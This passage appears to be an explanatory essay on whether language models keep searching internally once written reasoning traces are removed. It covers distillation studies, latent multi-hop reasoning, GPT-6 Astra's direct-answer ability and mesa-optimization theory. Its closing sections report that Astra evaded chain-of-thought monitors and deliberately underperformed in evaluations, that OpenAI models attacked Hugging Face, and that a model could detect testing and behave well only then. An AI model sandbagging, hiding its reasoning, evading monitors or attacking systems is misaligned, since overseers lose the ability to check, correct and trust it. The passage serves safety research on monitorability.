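Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and researchers knew exactly which traces they were trained on. Today's large reasoning models learn from long written reasoning that includes wrong turns and corrections, but often write less of it when used. A Korean report, SBS News' *"인간이 읽을 수 없는 지능이 나타났다"…선 넘기 시작한 GPT-6?*, cites OpenAI's documentation as saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes much shorter reasoning than earlier models and often none at all. Outsiders can't train a matched control for such a model, so the evidence is mostly test scores, along with a few studies of open models whose activations anyone can examine.

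### Training on the conclusions alone

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train a language model, Llama-2-70B-chat, to answer directly instead of writing out its reasoning. (Psychologists use "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking and "System 1" for fast, automatic thinking.) The model first answers a set of questions with a method that writes intermediate text. A program keeps the answers that stay the same over repeated attempts, or when the order of the options changes. The model then trains on the questions and these answers, without the intermediate text. This method drops all the written steps at once, unlike the internalization curriculum, which removes them gradually.

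Yu and colleagues tested four methods. Rephrase and Respond restates the question before answering it. System 2 Attention rewrites the prompt to leave out opinions and irrelevant details. Branch-Solve-Merge picks the better of two chatbot responses by listing criteria, scoring both on each one and averaging the scores. The fourth is ordinary chain of thought.

| Task | Written method | Direct answer (%) | With the written method (%) | Direct answer after distillation (%) |
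|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase and Respond | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | Rephrase and Respond | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the prompt | System 2 Attention | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging responses (agreement with people) | Branch-Solve-Merge | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics | Chain of thought | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

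The written method contributed little to some of these gains. On the last-letter task, training the model on its own consistent direct answers already raised accuracy to 69.5 per cent. The distillation took only three training steps, which probably taught the model what the task required rather than a new procedure. The distilled coin-flip model still wrote 50 tokens per response on average, enough to track the coin's state in writing.

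Branch-Solve-Merge is a more convincing case. The distilled judge writes four tokens, compared with about 2,100 for the full method, and it also did better than the full method on a second benchmark it had not trained on. The judging criteria don't depend on one another, so a network could weigh them in parallel, much as the network with dots could test pairs of numbers.

Distillation failed completely on school mathematics, where later steps need the results of earlier ones. This may be partly because only 57 per cent of the answers in the training set were correct. Removing the steps gradually had worked better for GPT-2 on the same kind of problem. None of the four methods produces a written search with dead ends, so these results don't show whether backtracking can be compressed in this way.

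### Two facts, one answer

A common test of unwritten reasoning is the two-hop question, which requires combining two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Language models can answer this by first writing that the performer is John Lennon, but they often fail on such questions when they have to answer immediately.

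A model that correctly names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may not have used the fact about John Lennon, because many texts mention both the song and Ono. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* therefore excludes questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the two facts in 80 per cent of cases when the unstated middle item was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year. Both kinds of question take two steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether a model can answer without writing them down.

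Extra positions help some recent models a little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer relatively easy mathematics competition problems immediately. It solved 45 per cent of them, and 51 per cent when filler text, such as a row of numbers, came before the answer. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. Unlike the small network trained on 3SUM, the model had not been trained specifically to use filler. Greenblatt notes that models released before 2024 did not benefit in this way.

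### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Astra does far better than its predecessors at answering without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task, in human working time, that the model gets right half the time when answering directly. Its rough estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly all the tasks in the test suite. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

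According to Subramani, who tested Astra for a post on the forum LessWrong, earlier models had horizons of 2 to 3 minutes, which had been doubling about once a year. At that pace, going from 3 minutes to 30 would have taken more than three years. He first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, so he wrote many new ones. He ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, telling both to give the answer as their first token. The interface showed no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model.

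One group of prompts asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain capital's airport is named. The versions differ in how they identify the capital:

| The capital in the question | Astra correct (%) | Sol correct (%) | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 | 50 |
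| the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| the same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. The last result may not reflect much reasoning, because many surnames have five to ten letters, and a guess within that range would be right about one time in six. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. Both models failed every time on a cipher they had to work out from a single example. He describes his tests as unsystematic, and they have no error bars.

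These failures also show that a time horizon is a poor measure of the number of dependent steps. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer the questions Astra misses, except the puzzles, in under two minutes.

Better performance without written steps doesn't show whether a model uses internal search, stepwise computation or a direct heuristic. Astra could use all three on the Danube question. It might look up the capital, the airport, the inventor and the number of letters in turn, which would be stepwise computation. To find the farthest-downstream capital, it might search by comparing several cities on the river, or it might recall the answer. It might also use a heuristic that associates the Danube directly with the inventor. Subramani thinks it unlikely that Astra skips steps on most of his questions. Finding out would require changing an intermediate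 item in the model's activations, which outside researchers can't access.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Subramani's leading hypothesis is that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing a token. A looped model automatically gets the second pass that Biran and others gave ordinary models by copying a late hidden state back into an earlier layer. However, Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats Astra's architecture as rumour, and SBS News reports that OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it. Even if Astra uses loops, its training data could account for part of the gain.

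### When the leading answer changes

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and public weights. Two layers run once at the start, a block of four then runs as many times as the experimenter chooses, and two more layers run once at the end. The number of loops varied randomly during training, so the final layers learned to produce an answer from the hidden state after any loop. Cui and Ye could therefore read the answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each loop. This is more reliable than the logit lens, which reads hidden states that later layers would normally still change.

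Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options, each in 25 different orders, and ran it for 30 loops. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye call such a change backtracking if one option leads for at least three loops in a row, and another later leads for at least three and is the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of runs. In 72 per cent of these cases, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

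They also report that runs with a flip were 34 per cent more accurate than the others. Only 52 per cent of flips ended on the correct answer, so runs without a flip must have been right about 39 per cent of the time. (If the gain were 34 percentage points, those runs would have scored 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.) This comparison between different questions can't show that flips improved accuracy, because flips may happen more often on questions the model is more likely to get right.

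Another problem with the breakdown of abandoned answers is that it includes no correct ones. The closest, second-closest and least similar wrong answers account for 72, 22 and 6 per cent, which adds up to 100. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer, which would be surprising for one that is wrong so often, or the count excludes those cases. If the accuracy comparison excludes them too, it makes flips look more helpful than they are. When only wrong answers are counted, the chance level for the closest one is 33 per cent, not the 25 per cent that Cui and Ye use.

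A flip can happen without backtracking in the sense used here, where the search abandons a candidate only after it fails. Suppose each option has a running score. "Fish" starts at 2 because it is closely associated with the question, and gains 0.1 per loop. "Echinoderm" starts at 1 and gains 0.3 per loop as the model retrieves facts about starfish. The scores are level at the fifth loop, and "echinoderm" leads from the sixth on. This meets Cui and Ye's definition of backtracking, although the model has only been refining an estimate.

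The same account explains their other results. When they replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones, the model's answer settled sooner, as expected if no wrong option has an early advantage. (The original questions took 54 per cent more loops than the easier ones, so the easier ones took 35 per cent fewer, not 54 per cent fewer as stated in the abstract.) When they removed the correct answer, the probabilities stayed spread out, as expected if no option gains much support.

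The model compares alternatives, but the question supplies them, and the model can score each one without working out where it leads. A better test would use options that fail for a reason the model has to derive. For example, a model asked which of 91, 93, 95 and 97 is prime might first favour 91 and then switch to 97. If erasing the information that 7 divides 91 made the model stay with 91, then finding that factor would have caused the switch. Cui and Ye did not intervene on the activations. They also don't mention any search traces in Huginn's training, so even clear evidence of backtracking wouldn't show that search learned from written traces had persisted inside the model.

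### Hidden states from failed reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) intervened on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran each model twice on 1,319 school mathematics problems, once asking it to reason step by step and once asking for only the answer. They then copied the hidden state at a single token of the written reasoning into the last prompt position of the answer-only run, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

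| Problems solved | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| with written reasoning | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| with a direct answer | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| with at least one of the copied states | 99.5 | 99.7 |

Llama's written reasoning had failed on about 200 problems. For all but six of them, at least one copied hidden state led to the right answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that hidden states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails.

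The figures in the last row count a problem as a success if any one of many attempts succeeded. The researchers tried every token of the written reasoning at about half the layers, so a 150-token response from Llama, which has 32 layers, would allow about 2,400 attempts.

Many of the successful attempts also included written steps, because the copied state often made the model start writing them out again despite the instruction not to. When Llama wrote out full reasoning after the intervention, it was right 62.5 per cent of the time. When it gave only a final answer, that fell to 10.8 per cent, barely more than the 8.7 per cent without any intervention. A model that usually solves such problems in writing will often solve one it has missed if it gets many fresh attempts, so the solution needn't have been present in the copied state.

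The most effective positions support this explanation. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, although the model had written little of its calculation by then. In Llama, states at verbs succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time and those at the results of calculations only 19.2 per cent. The copied states may carry a tendency to reason in writing, perhaps along with a plan for the problem. If they mainly carried a hidden solution, the states at results should have succeeded more often.

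The content of the states matters to some extent. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. But a random vector carries neither a solution nor a tendency to write out steps, so this control can't separate the two. A more informative control would copy states from the written reasoning for a different problem. If those worked nearly as well, the intervention would mostly be restarting written reasoning. To show that the model had an unspoken solution, the researchers would need to make it answer immediately after the intervention and find that states from the right problem still worked clearly better.

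## What persistence or collapse implies for mesa-optimization

A model that still answers well when it can no longer write out its search may be searching internally, which would make it a possible mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term and discusses when training is likely to produce one.

### The definition

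Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low error. They call training the base optimizer, and the error or reward it optimizes is the base objective. If training produces a network that also searches, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective.

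Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the optimizing. Similarly, a network that finds the goal in every maze may not be optimizing if it only applies rules found during training.

The safety concern is that a mesa-objective only has to agree with the base objective on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training doesn't show which. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would reach the wrong objects just as skilfully.

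### When training favours search

Varied tasks favour search, because a network that searches can work out answers to problems that training didn't prepare it for. Hubinger and colleagues describe this with a toy model of how much optimization each kind of problem receives:

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

N is the number of kinds of problem, each of which needs its own policy. P is the total optimization that training provides, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The network adds x bits by searching when it is given a problem, and f(x) is the part of P needed to produce a network that can do this. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into heuristics, split evenly across the N kinds of problem.

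For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a search that adds 10 bits to every kind of problem uses up 200 of them. With 10 kinds of problem, each gets 100 bits without search and 90 with it (80 + 10). With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without search and 18 with it (8 + 10).

Training also tends to favour compact solutions, and a search algorithm can be compact. A general method for finding paths takes up less space than a list of all the turns through a long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that under strong enough pressure for compactness, a network might learn to solve all mazes from training on a single one.

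Limits on computation have the opposite effect. Search takes time, so a penalty on running time favours heuristics learned during training. Storing intermediate results eases this limit, so Hubinger and colleagues consider recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from one step to the next, more likely to become mesa-optimizers.

Removing a search trace leaves the problems just as varied, but takes away most of the network's forward passes and all of its written intermediate steps. In the toy model, this lowers the maximum of x, the number of bits that the network's own search can add on each problem. If the best remaining search added 2 bits and used 150 of the 1,000 bits available from training, each of the 100 kinds of problem would get 10.5 bits, hardly more than the 10 it gets without search.

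Removing the trace favours internal search in two other ways. While the model writes a trace, much of the search happens in the text, so the network gains little from searching internally as well. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about systems with a built-in search program. Removing the trace takes away this substitute. Removing it gradually may also make an internal search easier to learn, because training changes the weights in small steps and rarely reaches a complicated algorithm unless partial versions already improve the answers. In multiplication, training on answers alone got stuck, while training that removed the written steps a few at a time did not.

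A limit on serial steps also affects some searches much more than others. A* examines states one after another and can't examine hundreds of them in a dozen layers, whereas set-merging can double its reach with every layer. Removing the trace should therefore favour searches that examine everything at once over searches that use each result to decide what to examine next. The 3SUM networks fit this prediction, since they learned to replace a written enumeration of pairs with dots but gained almost nothing from dots when the written trace was selective.

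The argument from compactness has less support. Su and colleagues' solution-only maze model was trained on 100,000 mazes but still did badly on new ones, probably because it had memorized plans. At least in that experiment, the pressure for compactness was too weak to produce a general path-finder.

### An objective of its own

If a maze network that answers without a trace does compare corridors, it is searching, but its criterion seems to come from outside the network. The prompt specifies the goal, and the rule that every move adds one to a path's length comes from A*. If the prompt specifies a different cell, the network outputs a route to that cell instead, much as a route planner would.

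This can satisfy the definition, which requires the network to represent an objective, but not one that differs from its training objective. A network that faithfully searches for the goal in its prompt could be a mesa-optimizer with a narrow and harmless objective. Its base objective is to predict the next token, not to find short routes, so searching for good routes serves the base objective only as long as the training text contains good routes.

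The objective would be the network's own in a stronger sense only if some part of the criterion came from the weights and stayed the same when the prompt changed. To test this, an experimenter could train a network on mazes whose goal is always in the top right quarter, then move the goal to the bottom left. If the network still compared routes but chose one that ended at the top right, it would be pursuing an objective that neither the prompt nor A* had given it.

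The clearest example so far of a learned search with its own criterion comes from a network that was not trained on search traces. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a recurrent network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reinforcement learning. The network stores its plans in grids of numbers, each for one direction of movement. A high number at a square means a box on that square will move in that direction.

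The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it, which is a form of backtracking. Where two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The solve rate fell by 41.3 per cent when 37 randomly chosen plan channels had their stored values from earlier steps erased, and by 10.5 per cent when the same was done to the 37 channels outside the plan. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend routes.

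Taufeeque and colleagues present this network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. They also found that its criterion for choosing a route differs from the reward it was trained on. The reward fell by 0.1 points for every step the network took, but the strength of a planned route doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects to the target first. The researchers could make it take the longer one by exploiting this.

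The difference is small, since the network still pushes boxes onto the targets shown on the board. But the researchers located the criterion inside the network and used it to predict the network's actions. Nobody has done this for a model trained on search traces.

The Sokoban network also supports the argument about stored results. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), it often paces before it acts, which gives it time to refine its plan. Continuous thoughts could give a transformer similar extra time, although GPT-2 made little use of them on graph problems.

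### Search and control

The standard definition of a mesa-optimizer leaves out systems that steer towards a goal without comparing options, such as thermostats. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this gap in *Selection vs Control* and proposes two terms in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, as the standard definition requires. A mesa-controller is any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, whether or not it searches, so every mesa-searcher is also a mesa-controller.

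Demski doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line around search. He describes a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables, and the systems trained on puzzles and arithmetic can be placed roughly along it:

| Kind of strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | the 3SUM network, if its dots check every pair of numbers |
| Search guided by heuristics | a written A* run |
| Direct calculation from knowledge of the problem | the multiplication network |
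| Simple decision rules | "turn towards the goal" |
| Lookup table | the memorized cryptarithm patterns |

Demski argues that an equally effective mesa-controller is as concerning as a mesa-searcher because the consequences are the same. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the term covers any highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding entirely myopic systems, though he was unsure how to define myopia. A network that only chooses the next cell of a maze and carries nothing over to the next problem would probably fall outside the revised definition, even if it searches.

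The case for treating search differently rests on how errors generalize. If a network learns a wrong rule for one situation, there is little reason to expect errors in the same direction elsewhere, whereas a network that represents a wrong goal and works out how to reach it will err in the same direction everywhere. Demski takes this argument seriously and suggests that explicitly representing a goal may matter more than search, though he still regards mesa-control in general as the thing to prevent. Hubinger and colleagues likewise acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

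### What each outcome would mean

If internal search persists after the trace is gone, the model optimizes in a way that readers of its output cannot see. In the maze with a dead-end corridor, the written plan turns right but doesn't show that the network considered turning left or why it decided against it. If the network's criterion were wrong, the error would show only on problems where the right criterion would lead to a different choice. The network could pursue the wrong criterion very competently on those problems, since a search adapts to new layouts.

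Stepwise computation inside a network can hide reasoning, but it doesn't optimize anything. The multiplication network computes hidden intermediate values but has no options to choose from. In other tasks, the hidden steps could matter a great deal. For example, a model might infer from several clues that it is being tested, then follow a learned rule to behave well in tests. This takes a chain of deductions but no search, and someone reading the answer would see neither the clues nor the conclusion.

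A network of direct heuristics is not a mesa-optimizer under the definition, but it can reproduce the preferences of the search that generated its training data. The chess engine Leela's policy was trained on how often a search visited each move. If that search had overvalued queens, the policy would probably have learned to protect queens too much, even if it never looked ahead. Training can also distort these preferences. In the "forgotten puzzles", Leela's policy gave low probability to winning moves that the search strongly favored.

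An agent that relies on heuristics can also pursue a wrong goal competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest needs a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth collecting every reachable key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its rewards.

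*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this environment to show why training can fail to reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests. But when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect at least seven keys it can't use.

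An agent could behave in much the same way without searching, by following the rule "go to the nearest key, and if there are none left, go to the nearest chest." The experiment therefore shows that a network can competently pursue the wrong goal, but not that it is a mesa-optimizer.

More varied training can remove such errors. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar problem in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to go to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. After training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent found coins wherever they were placed. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, more variety makes accidental goals less likely and search more likely.

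### "No search found, so no mesa-optimizer"

Suppose researchers remove the trace from an A* model, probe its activations for a frontier and find none. They can conclude that the model is not a mesa-optimizer only if their tests would have detected any form of search. This is doubtful, because set-merging has no frontier, and the network may store its candidates in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* criticizes the expectation that a network will contain a search module clearly separate from the rest.

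The inference is much stronger when researchers can say what the network does instead of searching. Brinkmann and colleagues could do this for their tree-climbing network, whose stepwise computation accounts for nearly all of its behavior on paths of up to five edges. Defenders of the inference can add that search takes a lot of computation at run time, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect networks that use far more computation in training than in operation to rely mostly on heuristics.

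Even if we correctly conclude that a network is not a mesa-optimizer, it doesn't follow that the network is safe. We would also have to assume that only mesa-optimizers pursue wrong goals, and the agent that collected useless keys is a reason to doubt this.

### "Trained on search, so search inside"

One could draw the opposite inference from the training data. *Three questions about mesa-optimizers* asks whether training a network on a task that clearly requires optimization would produce a mesa-optimizer. Training on A* traces seems like an especially direct way to produce one, since the network has to imitate an optimizer line by line.

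The argument is missing the premise that a network can imitate a search only by running one in its activations. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction is a counterexample, because it writes a flawless depth-first search by following a rule for the next move. Models trained on A* traces from the wrong mazes also learned to write searches that looked competent but had nothing to do with the maze they were solving. Once the trace is removed, good answers could come from a better representation of the maze or from less memorization, either of which could plausibly explain Dualformer's success.

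The best evidence for the inference comes from the 3SUM network, which learned to use its dots only when it also trained on written enumerations. If it uses the dots to test pairs of numbers, as Pfau and colleagues propose, then it has internalised a search that was written out in its training data. The Sokoban network and Saparov and colleagues' graph networks developed internal search without training on traces, so it would not be surprising if traces sometimes helped.

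Even then, the network would be searching for a way to reach a goal given in its prompt. To be a dangerous mesa-optimizer, it would also need an objective of its own that conflicts with what its developers want. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* describes a project that trained small transformers on mazes to find out what a search inside a network looks like. Such projects can test whether a network searches internally, but a maze offers few opportunities to test whether it has a conflicting objective.

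### Heuristics that steer a written search

Many systems combine learned heuristics with a written search. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown model, the network ranks the moves internally, and the text records the results. The network alone may not be an optimizer, but the network and its text together arguably are one.

The text may show only part of what determines the outcome. Suppose a language model plans a task by writing down options and comparing their drawbacks, and a learned heuristic determines which options it writes down. If the heuristic never produces the option of asking a person for permission, the model can compare the written options fairly and still make the wrong choice. A program can detect such gaps in an A* trace, because closing a cell should create all its open neighbours, but ordinary prose has no rule for which options must appear.

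The heuristic is also the part most likely to remain after the trace is removed. Without its written search, the Countdown model could probably still rank moves but could no longer recover from a bad one. In 97 per cent of the chess puzzles that Leela got wrong, playing out the correct move and the chosen move and comparing the resulting positions would have corrected the choice. Removing a written search can therefore leave a model's learned preferences in place while taking away a check on them, which can make its behaviour worse even without a mesa-optimizer.

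### What overseers lose

Developers use written reasoning to monitor their models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, gives two reasons why this can work. On hard tasks, a model may need to write its reasoning down because it can't do all the work in its activations. On easier tasks, it may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. The need is a more reliable basis for monitoring than the tendency, because a model can lose the tendency and still solve the task.

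Training that removes written steps weakens this basis. Dualformer, for example, no longer needs a trace for most large mazes. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing long reasoning could make models skip important steps, and that models reasoning in continuous thoughts might write no steps at all. They also point out that written reasoning can look harmless while the harmful part happens in the activations.

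*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. In the multiplication curriculum, each deleted token reduces coverage but leaves the remaining digits as legible as before, so checking only legibility would miss the loss.

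Even high scores on both measures would not show that a model used the reasoning it wrote. The models trained on A* traces from the wrong mazes found their routes without help from the content of their traces, so removing those traces would do little harm to monitoring. Removing the Countdown searches would do much more harm, because their text contains the steps that led to the solution.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"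 has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths", which suggests that shorter reasoning is not the only cause.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. But Astra can do much longer tasks without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could.

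OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If those flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less there. Scoring both models on their actions alone would show whether it does.

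The role of Astra's architecture is disputed. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that Astra is partly a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, and colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited this looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several critics worry less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

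Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave Kahn an example of what is at stake. After OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. Without written reasoning, investigators would still have had the record of the models' actions, but much less evidence of which alternatives the models considered and why they rejected them.

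OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. In a small maze network, an auditor could change the value attached to a rejected corridor and see whether the route changes. For Astra, only OpenAI and those it gives access to the activations could try a similar experiment, and they would first have to find out how the model represents its options.
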